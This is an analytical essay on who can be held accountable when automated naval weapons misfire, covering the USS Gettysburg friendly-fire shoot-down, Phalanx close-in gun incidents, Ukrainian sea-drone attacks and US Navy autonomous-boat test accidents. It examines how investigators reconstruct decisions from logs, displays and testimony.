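An "unknown" label can mean that an aircraft did not reply, or that the ship failed to process its reply. According to The Washington Times (2025), the operators who had just come on watch did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. They therefore had no particular reason to suspect the second explanation. Naval practice made the mistake more dangerous. *Friend or Foe* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1989) explains that an aircraft has to prove it is friendly, and that a ship will almost certainly treat it as hostile if it fails. That rule only makes sense if the ship can receive the proof, so the operators needed to know whether the IFF was working to interpret the label properly.

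The Navy has spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis faults since the shoot-down, but the software fault cannot fully explain why this ship fired on these aircraft. A Navy official told The War Zone that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers, and that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting.

### Training and challenge

The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shoot-down. Earlier, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. A strike group official told investigators that "we never really got a chance to learn from the integration". On the night of the shoot-down, members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand the timing of the air strikes or the plan for the jets' return. Some had been on duty for more than nine hours.

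The team did not know when the jets were due back or by what route. That knowledge would have given it a reason, independent of IFF, to question tracks labelled "unknown" near the carrier. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, also treated equipment and crew as separate problems in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. He said that faulty equipment meant the ship might misidentify aircraft, and that the people at the air-defence stations were not trained or proficient enough.

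Investigators also found a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when someone else seems to be making a mistake. They concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shoot-down. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), they also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The shout of "abort" stopped an engagement, but the ship had already fired twice.

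Months before the Navy released its report, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. According to his unnamed informants, one operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the first jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. Another reportedly recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the software. Eyer also writes that a woman on the carrier said over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not insist.

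The Navy's public summary confirms none of these details, though they are compatible with the finding about backup. If the story of the button is true, the investigators separated equipment problems from failures to challenge too neatly, because an operator tried to pass on the correct identification and the equipment failed to deliver it.

### Which information counts

Investigators called the decision to shoot "neither reasonable nor prudent". The War Zone quotes them as judging the decision against the "totality of information available to" the captain, while Breaking Defense describes the same standard as the information available to the crew. These are different tests, because the crew collectively knows much that never reaches the captain, and the strike group as a whole knows even more.

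What Hodges believed at the time is a reasonable defence of the first shot. His ship had just been fighting off missiles and drones, the contacts were unidentified, his team took them for cruise missiles, and people aboard thought the friendly jets had landed. If the contacts had been cruise missiles, he might have lost the ship by waiting to be certain.

The defence is weaker if he must also answer for what he could have found out. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have identified the jets as friendly. He could have asked whether the IFF was working, or checked with the carrier whether all its aircraft had landed. The defence fails altogether if he is judged by what the strike group knew, since the jets were on their approach to the Truman.

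The investigators wrote that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team was "unable to help him regain it". That would excuse him under the narrowest test, but they still held him responsible, in part because he could have understood and mitigated the equipment defects and his watchstanders' lack of proficiency. They therefore judged his earlier management of the ship as well as his decision to fire.

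This standard is sensible for faults that a captain knows about or could discover, but harsh if, as Eyer's informants claimed, the Navy's engineers delivered software with serious faults without telling the crew. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes would also have fared worse under this standard than he did in the Fogarty report.

### The second missile

The choice of standard affects how the second launch is judged. During the 92 seconds after the first launch, at least some people in the strike group began to realise that the target had been friendly. Judged by what the group knew, firing again was a mistake that someone should have prevented. Task & Purpose reports that investigators thought the admiral should have stopped it.

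If we judge Hodges only on what he knew, our verdict on the second shot depends on whether a warning reached him in time. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire were "ignored or unheard". If he did not hear one before the second launch, he was acting on the same mistaken belief as before, and the second shot was no less reasonable than the first, but it was far worse if he heard one and fired anyway. A reviewer would need to know when each call went out, on which circuit, and who in the combat information center was listening on that circuit.

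The same timing affects the case against the admiral's staff. The battle watch captain was silent for almost five minutes, but an order had to arrive within 92 seconds to stop the ship firing on the second crew. More than three minutes of the silence came after the second launch, when only the third jet was still in danger. The staff had little time before that launch to notice a mistake, believe it and get an order through, but they had enough to say "hold fire" if they had any doubt.

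Reviewing everything the strike group knew is the better way to find where information stopped being passed on, but it is a poor basis for blaming one officer unless the evidence also shows what reached that officer or what the officer should have asked.

### A record that repeats the mistake

The tapes from the Vincennes contradicted its crew's account, but even a perfect recording of the Gettysburg's screens would tend to support its captain. It would show tracks labelled "unknown", as the crew remembered them.

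A reviewer needs evidence from outside such a picture to discover that it is wrong, such as the aircraft's own transmissions, the tracks held by the carrier and other ships, maintenance reports and the list of known software defects. Some of that evidence can be lost. The Navy did not recover the first Super Hornet, so its transponder is probably at the bottom of the Red Sea. The second jet landed safely, so its transponder was not lost. The cruiser had labelled both jets "unknown", which makes a fault in one aircraft's transponder an unlikely explanation.

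When a crew misreads a correct display, the reviewer mostly asks who read it, how it presented the data and what distracted them. If the display itself was degraded, the reviewer must find out who knew, whether they told the people using it, and whether those people should have stopped trusting it. The Gettysburg investigators had to do both, because the crew had other evidence that the jets were friendly even without reliable IFF. They therefore needed a history of the equipment's faults and of who had reported them to whom, as well as records of what the screens showed.

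### Eleven months and a redacted report

On the day of the shoot-down, US Central Command said the cruiser had hit one F/A-18 that was "flying off" the Truman. The public learned about the second jet from a Fox News source, who also said the aircraft had been lining up to land (The Maritime Executive, *Report USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet*).

In January 2025 Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, announced three reviews but declined to discuss details while they were under way, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy’s vice chief speaks out on friendly fire* (2025). Protecting witnesses' recollections from a public argument is a good reason for some delay, but the Navy released the findings more than eleven months after the event. In the meantime, accounts the aviators had shared with squadron mates appeared on social media. Investigators explained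 that the aircrew were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent a repeat and nobody being held accountable.

The Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four reports on the Truman group's mishaps that the Navy released that day. The Navy blacked out names, punishments and many of the conclusions. Hodges had left the ship in January 2025. Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times reports that he left at the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted report leaves unclear whether the Navy fired him for cause. A senior official said, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," and added that top commanders had judged the disciplinary actions appropriate.

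The Navy has reason to hide how its identification systems fail, since an enemy could exploit the weaknesses. But the public version lists IFF faults and leaves out the punishments, so operational secrecy explains only part of the omissions. Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaida attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers need to see such investigations to understand the causes and who was held accountable. With so many conclusions hidden, the public cannot fully check whether the findings follow from the evidence, or whether the Navy punished people in proportion to their part in the mistake.

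The Navy did not quite blame the captain alone, as Eyer had predicted it would. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off the investigation, wrote that he had himself "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and its proficiency. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot tell whether any senior officer faced consequences for that failure.

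## Automatic close-in guns: decisions made before the threat appears

The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg each decided to fire at a particular aircraft. When a crew puts a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, the gun selects its own targets without anyone deciding to fire at each one. The last human choice may have come hours before the target appeared.

Phalanx is a close-in weapon system meant to stop missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. It combines a 20 mm gun and its own radar on one mount, and the US Navy first installed it on a ship in 1980. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target autonomously, then assess whether the target has been destroyed.

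The search radar scans for objects around the ship, and the computer checks whether each one is approaching, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between minimum and maximum values that the crew can adjust within limits. If the object meets all three criteria, the mount turns towards it and a second, more precise radar tracks it. At about 2 km, the gun either fires or recommends firing to an operator, depending on the mode the crew has chosen. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, which would empty its magazine in about 20 seconds.

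An officer can learn these tests and roughly predict what the gun will shoot at. But the tests concern only how an object moves, and the gun does not use IFF, so a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship could pass all of them.

### How much time there is

A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon until it is quite close. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it is about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres. (The 4.1 allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere.) For a radar 20 m up and a missile 5 m above the sea, that gives:

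4.1 × (√20 + √5) = 4.1 × (4.47 + 2.24) ≈ 27.5 km

| Distance to the ship | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5 km (radar horizon) | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 2 km (gun range) | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

The slower speed is close to that of the cruise missiles the Houthis have fired in the Red Sea, which fly at around 1,100 km an hour according to *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024).

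In 92 seconds, a practised team could report the contact, check it against known friendly aircraft, fire a missile and launch decoys. It might also get an answer to one question by radio, but the Gettysburg's two launches were also 92 seconds apart, and nobody managed to stop the second. In 31 seconds, someone could launch decoys and confirm that the gun was in the right mode, but would probably not have time to check the target's identity with another ship. In the last seven seconds, an operator who was already watching could stop the gun if someone shouted a warning. Two seconds is too short for any useful decision.

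Having an operator approve each burst would use up much of this time. If the gun asks for permission at 2 km and the operator needs two seconds to read the request and press a button, the slower missile will be 1.4 km away by then and the faster one 200 m away. At 200 m, the wreckage would probably hit the ship even if the gun destroyed the missile. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes these guns as built for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

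The calculation assumes that the crew notices the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon. Radar clutter from waves may delay detection, while an aircraft with radar can detect the missile beyond the ship's horizon and give more warning.

On 30 January 2024, the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile in the Red Sea, in circumstances close to those in the bottom row of the table. American ships had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. At Tollast's speed, a missile takes over 40 seconds to travel that far. This one came within a mile, or five to six seconds, of the ship. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) declined to explain why the ship had used its last-resort gun and not a longer-range weapon.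 None of these reports gives the gun's mode, so they don't show whether a person approved the burst.

### A gun left on stand-by

Crews have good reason not to keep Phalanx in automatic mode all the time. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles into the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Three days later the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept the ship's Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that he would have been derelict to do otherwise because so many friendly aircraft flew in the region.

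Brindel also said that his crew had been switching the gun to automatic when the first missile hit, but Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the official investigation, found that it had been on stand-by throughout the attack. Nobody had even put it into its manual anti-aircraft mode. According to Sharp's report, which the US Navy (2018) has released with redactions, the gun's operator had gone to the toilet almost 20 minutes earlier, and the captain and the officers on watch had different beliefs about the ship's state of readiness. Brindel knew that the gun had intermittently failed a test, but had chosen not to report the fault.

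Sharp concluded that the ship's weapons, "if properly employed", could have defended it without it taking the first hit (Los Angeles Times, *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*). The Navy reprimanded Brindel and his Tactical Action Officer, who accepted accountability for the ship's "lack of readiness" (Los Angeles Times, *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*).

Brindel had a sound reason to avoid automatic mode, but it did not justify leaving the gun unattended on stand-by while an Iraqi jet approached. Sharp could distinguish the two even without a shot to review, because he had testimony about who was at which post, evidence of the gun's mode, and radio traffic that another frigate had recorded.

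### USS Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles away. Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile, which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material used as a decoy against missiles. The Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic engagement mode, fired a short burst at the chaff. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. One penetrated a bulkhead and passed through a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

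The US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* gives this version, with the burst during the Silkworm attack. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later, after the Gloucester had left. In that account, the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned that a missile was probably coming. The Missouri launched chaff, which fell between the two American ships, and the Jarrett's gun was already set to engage automatically.

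The two accounts agree that the gun was on automatic and that the Missouri launched the chaff, and neither suggests that anyone on the Jarrett chose the chaff as a target. They differ on whether the Silkworm was still in the air at the time, which matters for judging the Jarrett's crew. If it was, they had an obvious reason to have the gun on automatic. If it had already gone, a reviewer would want to know who had decided to leave the gun on, and whether that person knew the Missouri might launch chaff in the gun's line of fire.

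The Pentagon wrote that "for some reason" the gun "malfunctioned". A malfunction is plausible, since chaff soon slows to the speed of the wind and the gun is supposed to ignore slow objects. But the cloud may instead have briefly produced radar returns that met the gun's criteria. In that case the gun worked as designed, and the mistake was to leave it on automatic with a friendly ship behind the chaff. The gun's speed settings and radar data from that day might have shown which happened. The Pentagon's account comes from an inquiry into exposure to depleted uranium ammunition, so it covers where the rounds went in more detail than why the gun fired them.

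### The Yūgiri, 1996

Japan's investigation of a later accident found a clearer human error. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri. The gun hit the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected, and the Yūgiri rescued them.

Officials first suspected a fault in the gun, and Japanese defence officials said it was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the plane (The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996)). In October, investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position. They also faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake (The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996)).

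None of the reports specifies whether the gun was waiting for permission to shoot or whether the officer's order to fire released it to engage by itself. In either case, a person had to establish where the aircraft was before letting the gun fire, but did not.

How much time the officer had is also uncertain. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots but reports two lengths for the tow cable. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, so it would have followed roughly 25 seconds later, long enough to let the plane pass and then release the gun. A Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long, which would make the gap about half a second and put much of the blame on whoever planned the exercise.

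### What a reviewer can examine

After an automatic engagement, an investigator can still ask why the crew switched the gun on. That means finding out what warning they had, who gave the order and whether the gun was known to be faulty.

The investigator can also examine the limits the crew set. A gun that may fire only towards the open sea is much safer than one that may fire towards the rest of the formation, and a high minimum target speed excludes many harmless objects. Someone has to record these settings, because the crew may change them after an accident and the gun's behaviour is hard to explain without them.

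Choosing good settings depends on knowing where friendly ships and aircraft are and what they are about to do. On the Jarrett, that would have included knowing that the Missouri was likely to use chaff. The Gettysburg's watch team did not know this about its own carrier's jets, and a team in that position should not set a gun to automatic in the carrier's direction. Investigators can check what a team knew against flight schedules, the ship's tracks and the messages it received.

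The decision to leave the gun on is harder to examine, because it may involve no order or keystroke. An officer who reconsiders it every ten minutes and keeps the gun on leaves the same record as one who has forgotten about it. Navies could require the watch to log a fresh decision at set intervals and whenever something important changes, such as when friendly aircraft approach or an attack ends.

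### Whether that is enough

There is a strong case that reviewing these earlier decisions is enough for a gun that protects its own ship. An essay in War on the Rocks uses ship self-defence to argue that keeping a human in the loop can work less well than leaving the human out. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* adds that control is also exercised by designers and by the planner who authorises a weapon's use in a particular setting. Governments have also made allowances for such weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive exempts supervised defensive systems from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons, and Singapore has based an argument on air defence at the talks in Geneva.

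The case is strongest when the gun covers only a couple of kilometres of sea, and only during an attack. Very few harmless objects fly just above the waves towards a warship at 300 metres a second, and the crew can know about most that might. The table also shows how little a person could add at the moment of firing.

Bode and Watts (2021) disagree in *Meaning-less Human Control*, which catalogues 28 air defence systems and studies in detail four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that automation had left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, human control matters most when a weapon is used, and operators then need to understand the system and the situation and be able to scrutinise the system's choice of target. They also worry that decades of using air defence systems have led governments, almost unnoticed, to accept less human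 control.

Bode and Watts's detailed cases are all failures, so we cannot tell from them how often such arrangements work. Several involve operators, including Captain Rogers of the Vincennes, who had much longer than two seconds. Nobody could scrutinise a target in the last 2 km of a supersonic missile's flight, so requiring scrutiny at that stage would mean giving up automatic defence against such missiles. But they are right to worry about the precedent, because the argument for Phalanx depends on limits that another weapon may not have.

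Suppose a navy gives a weapon a radius of 20 km instead of 2 km and leaves it on for a day instead of ten minutes. If traffic is steady, the number of vessels entering the weapon's area is roughly proportional to the radius multiplied by the time, so about 1,440 times as many would enter. The officer who switched it on could not know about most of them in advance.

Adding new kinds of target weakens the argument further. The current version of Phalanx can also engage small fast boats, helicopters and drones, although the US Navy describes automatic engagement only for missiles and fast aircraft. A boat's speed and course do not show whether it is an attacker or a lifeboat. But a boat travelling at 40 knots takes about 97 seconds to cover the last 2 km, so the crew usually has time to look at it through the gun's camera and decide whether to fire. The crew would have less time for each boat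 in a swarm.

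## Uncrewed surface boats: Ukraine's attacks and the US Navy's trials

Some of the small, fast boats that a warship's guns must now stop have no crew. Ukraine has sent explosive boats against Russia's Black Sea Fleet since 2022, and the US Navy is buying boats meant to need much less human steering. A person steers most of the Ukrainian boats and picks their targets, so those boats are not autonomous weapon systems. But that person may be hundreds of miles away and see the target only through a camera, so both the judgement and any later review of it depend on a radio link.

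### Who steers, and what the operator sees

Two Ukrainian agencies have carried out the best-known attacks. Group 13, a unit of military intelligence, uses Magura boats, and the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) uses Sea Baby boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Ukraine's boats are mainly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each. The Daily Observer reported that officials at a demonstration that October said operators pilot the Sea Baby from a control centre inside a van.

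An operator described the work to CNN after Magura boats sank the Russian missile boat Ivanovets in February 2024. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drone operator reveals details of destroying Russian boat Ivanovets*, operators control the boats over Starlink, a satellite internet service, and can program a route in advance for a long crossing. The pilot still monitors the boat's movement constantly, and the operator compared the steering to "jeweler's work". Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, explains in the institute's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that video from the boats also helps operators classify targets.

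A camera on a small boat can show that the ship ahead is a warship, which is most of what an operator needs to know when attacking an enemy navy in wartime. The camera is less useful against other targets. The Kyiv Independent's *SBU reveals next-gen Sea Baby naval drones* reported that the SBU says it also used Sea Babies in an attack on the Crimea Bridge in June 2025. The bridge carries civilian traffic, and an operator viewing it from the water cannot tell how much the Russian army relies on it or who is driving across. Planners have to assess those things beforehand, and a reviewer would find the assessments in the planners' papers, not the video.

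Public accounts give much less detail about who approves a strike. Thirteen days after the Ivanovets sank, Group 13 destroyed the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov. The unit's commander, call sign Thirteen, recalls in Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025) that the boats had set out for a different target. New intelligence then showed a Russian ship heading towards them, and the operators quickly redirected the boats. The commander may have approved the new target on the spot, in which case an investigator would look for a conversation. Or the operators may have had standing permission to attack any Russian warship they met, and the investigator would look for a mission order instead.

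The boats also attack in groups. The commander calls the first one a "bully" and says it doesn't matter where it hits as long as it starts a fight (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *The first drone is a “bully* (2024)). Later boats may therefore approach a ship that is already on fire or sinking. A reviewer would need reliably synchronised video from each boat to judge whether a later hit was still necessary, or whether the crew were already abandoning ship. Outsiders have only the clips Ukraine chose to release.

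### What Ukraine has handed to software

The pre-programmed crossing is the best-supported example, because an operator who uses it described it. The evidence for software that helps with targeting is weaker. In October 2025 the SBU showed journalists a Sea Baby carrying a machine gun with an automatic aiming system, and Brigadier General Ivan Lukashevych said the new boats have AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting (Euronews, 2025). The demonstration is evidence that the gun exists, but it doesn't show how well the software tells one vessel from another, or whether anyone has relied on it in combat.

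How the software uses its answer also matters. If it only keeps the gun pointed at a boat the operator has picked, the operator has still chosen the target. If it labels the boat an enemy, it affects what the operator believes, and automation bias becomes a danger. If "friend or foe" is a literal description, the software has no category for merchant ships or fishing boats.

Newer uses put a second vehicle between the operator and the target. In late July 2026, Magura boats carried small aerial drones towards occupied Crimea. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, the drones struck the command vehicle of one Russian radar and the interrogator of an IFF system (Levytska (2026), in *Magura drone carriers struck Russian radar assets in occupied Crimea*). These were FPV drones, which a pilot normally flies using video from an onboard camera. A reviewer would have to account for two craft,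 possibly with different pilots and separate links.

Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian manufacturer, claimed that in April 2026 one of its interceptors, launched from a boat, shot down a Shahed attack drone for the first time. Janes reports that, according to the company, a human operator piloted the interceptor. The makers' claims about these new uses don't describe a boat that chooses its own targets, and none of the reported attacks clearly shows one.

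### When the link drops

Operators can lose the link for many reasons, including a decision by the company that provides it. The 2025 Reuters story that quoted Kaushal reported that Elon Musk ordered a shutdown of Starlink in Ukraine. Russia also depends on Starlink. Ukrainian forces found Starlink terminals on Russian sea drones they destroyed in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s sea drones run on smuggled Starlink*.

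None of these accounts covers what a boat does once it loses contact. Broadly, its designers can have it abort, wait or continue.

A boat that aborts may turn for home, stop its engines or destroy itself. Aborting is the easiest choice to defend because no attack follows without a person's judgement. But Lukashevych said the new Sea Babies have multilayered self-destruct systems to prevent capture, and a boat that blows itself up also destroys its onboard log. The reviewer then has only what the control station saved before the link failed. That record is usually enough if nobody was near the boat, but much less adequate if the boat exploded beside a trawler.

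Waiting keeps the attack possible and leaves the decision with a person. The operator's knowledge goes out of date in the meantime, so the operator should identify the target again when the picture returns, and the record should show the new identification. A boat drifting without instructions is also a hazard to anything nearby.

Continuing an attack after the link fails is the hardest option to review, and much depends on whether the target can move. A commander who approves an attack on a pier can assess it before launch, and the pier will still be there if the link fails, although the people on it may have changed. Suppose instead that the operator identifies a ship moving at 15 knots and then loses the picture. After five minutes, the ship could be anywhere within 1.25 nautical miles of where the operator last saw it, an area of about 5 square nautical miles. After ten minutes, the area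 is about 20 square nautical miles, because it grows with the square of the time. Unless the boat's software can identify the same ship again, it may attack whichever vessel it finds there. If the software does identify the ship, the boat is an autonomous weapon system for the last part of the trip, even if a person steered it across the Black Sea until then.

The military argument for letting a boat continue its attack after the link is lost is serious, since an enemy who can interrupt the link will defeat every boat that aborts. But continuing makes the attack much harder to review. A successful attack destroys the boat and its log, and the copy ashore ends when the link is lost, so the attack with the least human involvement also leaves the least evidence. Reviewers have only the setting that someone chose before launch, the time of the last contact and the last picture the operator saw.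 A navy could reasonably let boats continue towards fixed military targets and make them abort when the target is a ship, provided that it records who chose the setting and why.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) similarly encourages civilian operators of uncrewed craft to be ready to discuss their control modes and their procedures for lost communications before they start. The guidance is not binding and exempts government vessels, including the Navy's.

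### Two accidents off California

The US Navy set out to develop fleets of boats that move in swarms without human command, a harder task than Ukraine took on. Two tests of such boats went wrong within weeks of each other in the summer of 2025.

The boats in the first test were GARCs (Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft), speedboats about five metres long made by BlackSea Technologies. The Pentagon was testing rival software written by L3Harris and Anduril to run them. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives the most detailed account of what happened on 23 June, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026).

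Support vessels were towing the GARCs out to sea from a harbour near Port Hueneme, with the GARCs' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. Then the autonomy mode came on in a boat running the L3Harris software. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was tied to a towboat. It sped off on its line, alternately accelerating and slowing, and began to swing from side to side in front of the towboat. The towboat's captain had no way to take control. His vessel capsized and threw him into the water, and the GARC turned round and came back at speed. Another captain steered his vessel between the GARC and the man, and a third towboat picked the man up. He escaped serious injury. The episode lasted three minutes.

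A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released a lock meant to keep the boat out of autonomy mode. Releasing the lock allowed the boat to enter that mode, but Manson does not say where the command to switch modes came from. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company.

In the other accident, in July, a Corsair made by Saronic stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a GARC hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed in the water. According to The Maritime Executive, the video shows the GARC hitting a wave just before the collision and apparently continuing on its course afterwards. Public reports don't specify whether software or a person was steering the GARC, so it is unclear whether a program failed to detect the stationary boat or an operator failed to look.

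A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. The Navy does not appear to have published its findings on either accident, so this explanation rests on one anonymous source and Manson's reporting.

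After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth close to $20 million. Reuters could not establish why. The Navy's purchasing office for uncrewed vessels was also under review because of a series of setbacks. Engineers added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands and made the boats prominently display their current mode. The rival companies agreed to share safety lessons.

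Displaying the mode makes the boat more legible, because a towboat captain can now see when the boat under tow is no longer passive. Manson mentions no change that would let the captain stop that boat.

### An instruction carried out too literally

The 80-metre rule makes good sense in open water, but a boat on a short towline cannot follow it, and its attempts to do so endangered the people the rule was meant to protect.

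Oliver Thompson, director of engineering at the software supplier MarineAI, calls this kind of failure the "genie problem". In an article published in March 2026 by the Royal Institution of Naval Architects, he describes an operator who believes an instruction is precise, and a system that technically fulfils it with results the operator did not anticipate. The label fits the first part of the June accident well but not the end, because a boat keeping its distance should not have headed back towards the towboat. Manson writes that the reasons it did so remain unclear.

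With an armed boat, this sort of failure could be hard to detect from the records. Suppose an officer orders a patrol boat to keep other vessels a kilometre away from a tanker. The officer expects it to sound a horn and block their path, but ramming a fishing boat would also satisfy the order. The log would show a valid order and a boat that obeyed it. To find the mistake, a reviewer would need to know what the officer meant, how the software translated the order into limits and goals, and whether training had warned the officer about the difference. The problem is worse when people must write the whole order in machine-readable form hours in advance.

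Thompson argues that software should propose options while people keep the authority to act, and that operators must be able to see what an uncrewed vessel is deciding and intervene. He would allow more independence in navigation and collision avoidance, which are fairly bounded problems with established rules, than in managing a mission. This division is sensible, and somewhat more credible because it comes from a company that sells autonomy. But the rule that caused trouble in June was about keeping clear of other objects, the sort of task he considers safest to hand over. It caused trouble because the boat was following it in a situation nobody had intended it for.

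### Three good logs and no answer

A boat's hull and autonomy software may come from different companies, as they did for the GARC, which also accepted messages from an operator ashore. The Navy wants such combinations because it can then replace one supplier's software without buying a new boat. The U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025) describes work on government and industry autonomy software, and a prototype built to accept third-party programs through standard interfaces.

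This arrangement can defeat an investigation even when every recorder works. Take an imaginary boat that lies still and then suddenly accelerates into a ferry. Its engine controller accepts throttle commands both from the shore station and from the autonomy software, but does not record which of them sent a command. Three companies hand over their logs:

| Log | Time by its own clock | Entry |
|---|---|---|
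| Shore station | 10:00:04.8 | Throttle command sent |
| Engine controller | 10:00:05.2 | Throttle command accepted, engine to 60% |
| Autonomy software | 10:00:05.6 | Throttle command sent |

Either command could have moved the boat, even though all three logs are complete and nobody falsified them. The logged times suggest that the shore station's command did, because the autonomy software sent its command only after the engine had responded. But if the software's clock was half a second fast, its command went out at 10:00:05.1 by the engine controller's clock, just early enough to be the cause. Each supplier also has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation that blames the other.

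The remedy is routine and fairly cheap. All the components should keep the same time, and each command should carry its sender's identity and a serial number that every recipient records. The Navy would also need a contractual right to read every supplier's log without asking permission. The Vincennes investigators had an easier job in this respect because a single combat system had recorded most of what they needed.

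Better logs would show which component sent the last command, but that component is not always the one at fault. In June the autonomy software apparently drove the boat, but an operator had released the lock, and someone had designed a lock that one mistaken message could release from the dock. If communication between the systems also broke down, as the source told Reuters, an investigator would have to compare what one component sent with what the next received, and neither supplier's log contains both.

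Someone in the Navy has to write these requirements into every contract, and for years it was unclear who. Navy officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, that a lack of formal responsibilities for autonomous systems was causing inefficiency and confusion. Later in 2025, the Navy put one executive in charge of purchasing these systems, according to GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026). A single buyer could require a common log format.

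### From trials to combat

Manson writes that, at the time of the accidents, the people running the Pentagon's programme were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. Within about a year, the US military was using uncrewed boats in war. Jeans (2026) reported for Reuters that in March 2026 the Pentagon confirmed it had deployed uncrewed speedboats for patrols in its operations against Iran, the first time it had acknowledged using them in an active conflict. According to The Jerusalem Post, GARCs had by then logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on those patrols. Those figures imply an average speed of about five knots, which is much less demanding than a swarm attack.

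On 12 July 2026 three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base, the first American attack with sea drones (Schogol, 2026, *US uses drone boats for first time in latest Iran strikes*). A maintenance facility doesn't move, so commanders could have fully assessed the target before launch. In its announcement, the military did not say whether people steered the boats in. The boats' reputation for autonomy doesn't settle this, because when a Corsair rescued a helicopter crew off Oman a month earlier, two experts thought a person had probably been controlling it remotely (BBC, *What we know about US sea drone used in helicopter crew rescue*). The public record of the attack consists of a short statement and 24 seconds of video (CENTCOM, 2026, *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran*).

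The Navy is now buying bigger craft, while lawyers still argue over whether a vessel with nobody aboard can be a warship. In September 2026 it ordered 30 medium uncrewed vessels, ten each from Saronic, HII and Galliano Marine Services, at an average of $40 million apiece. It expects the first before fiscal year 2027 ends. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports that by late October a medium-class drone boat was deploying for the first time.

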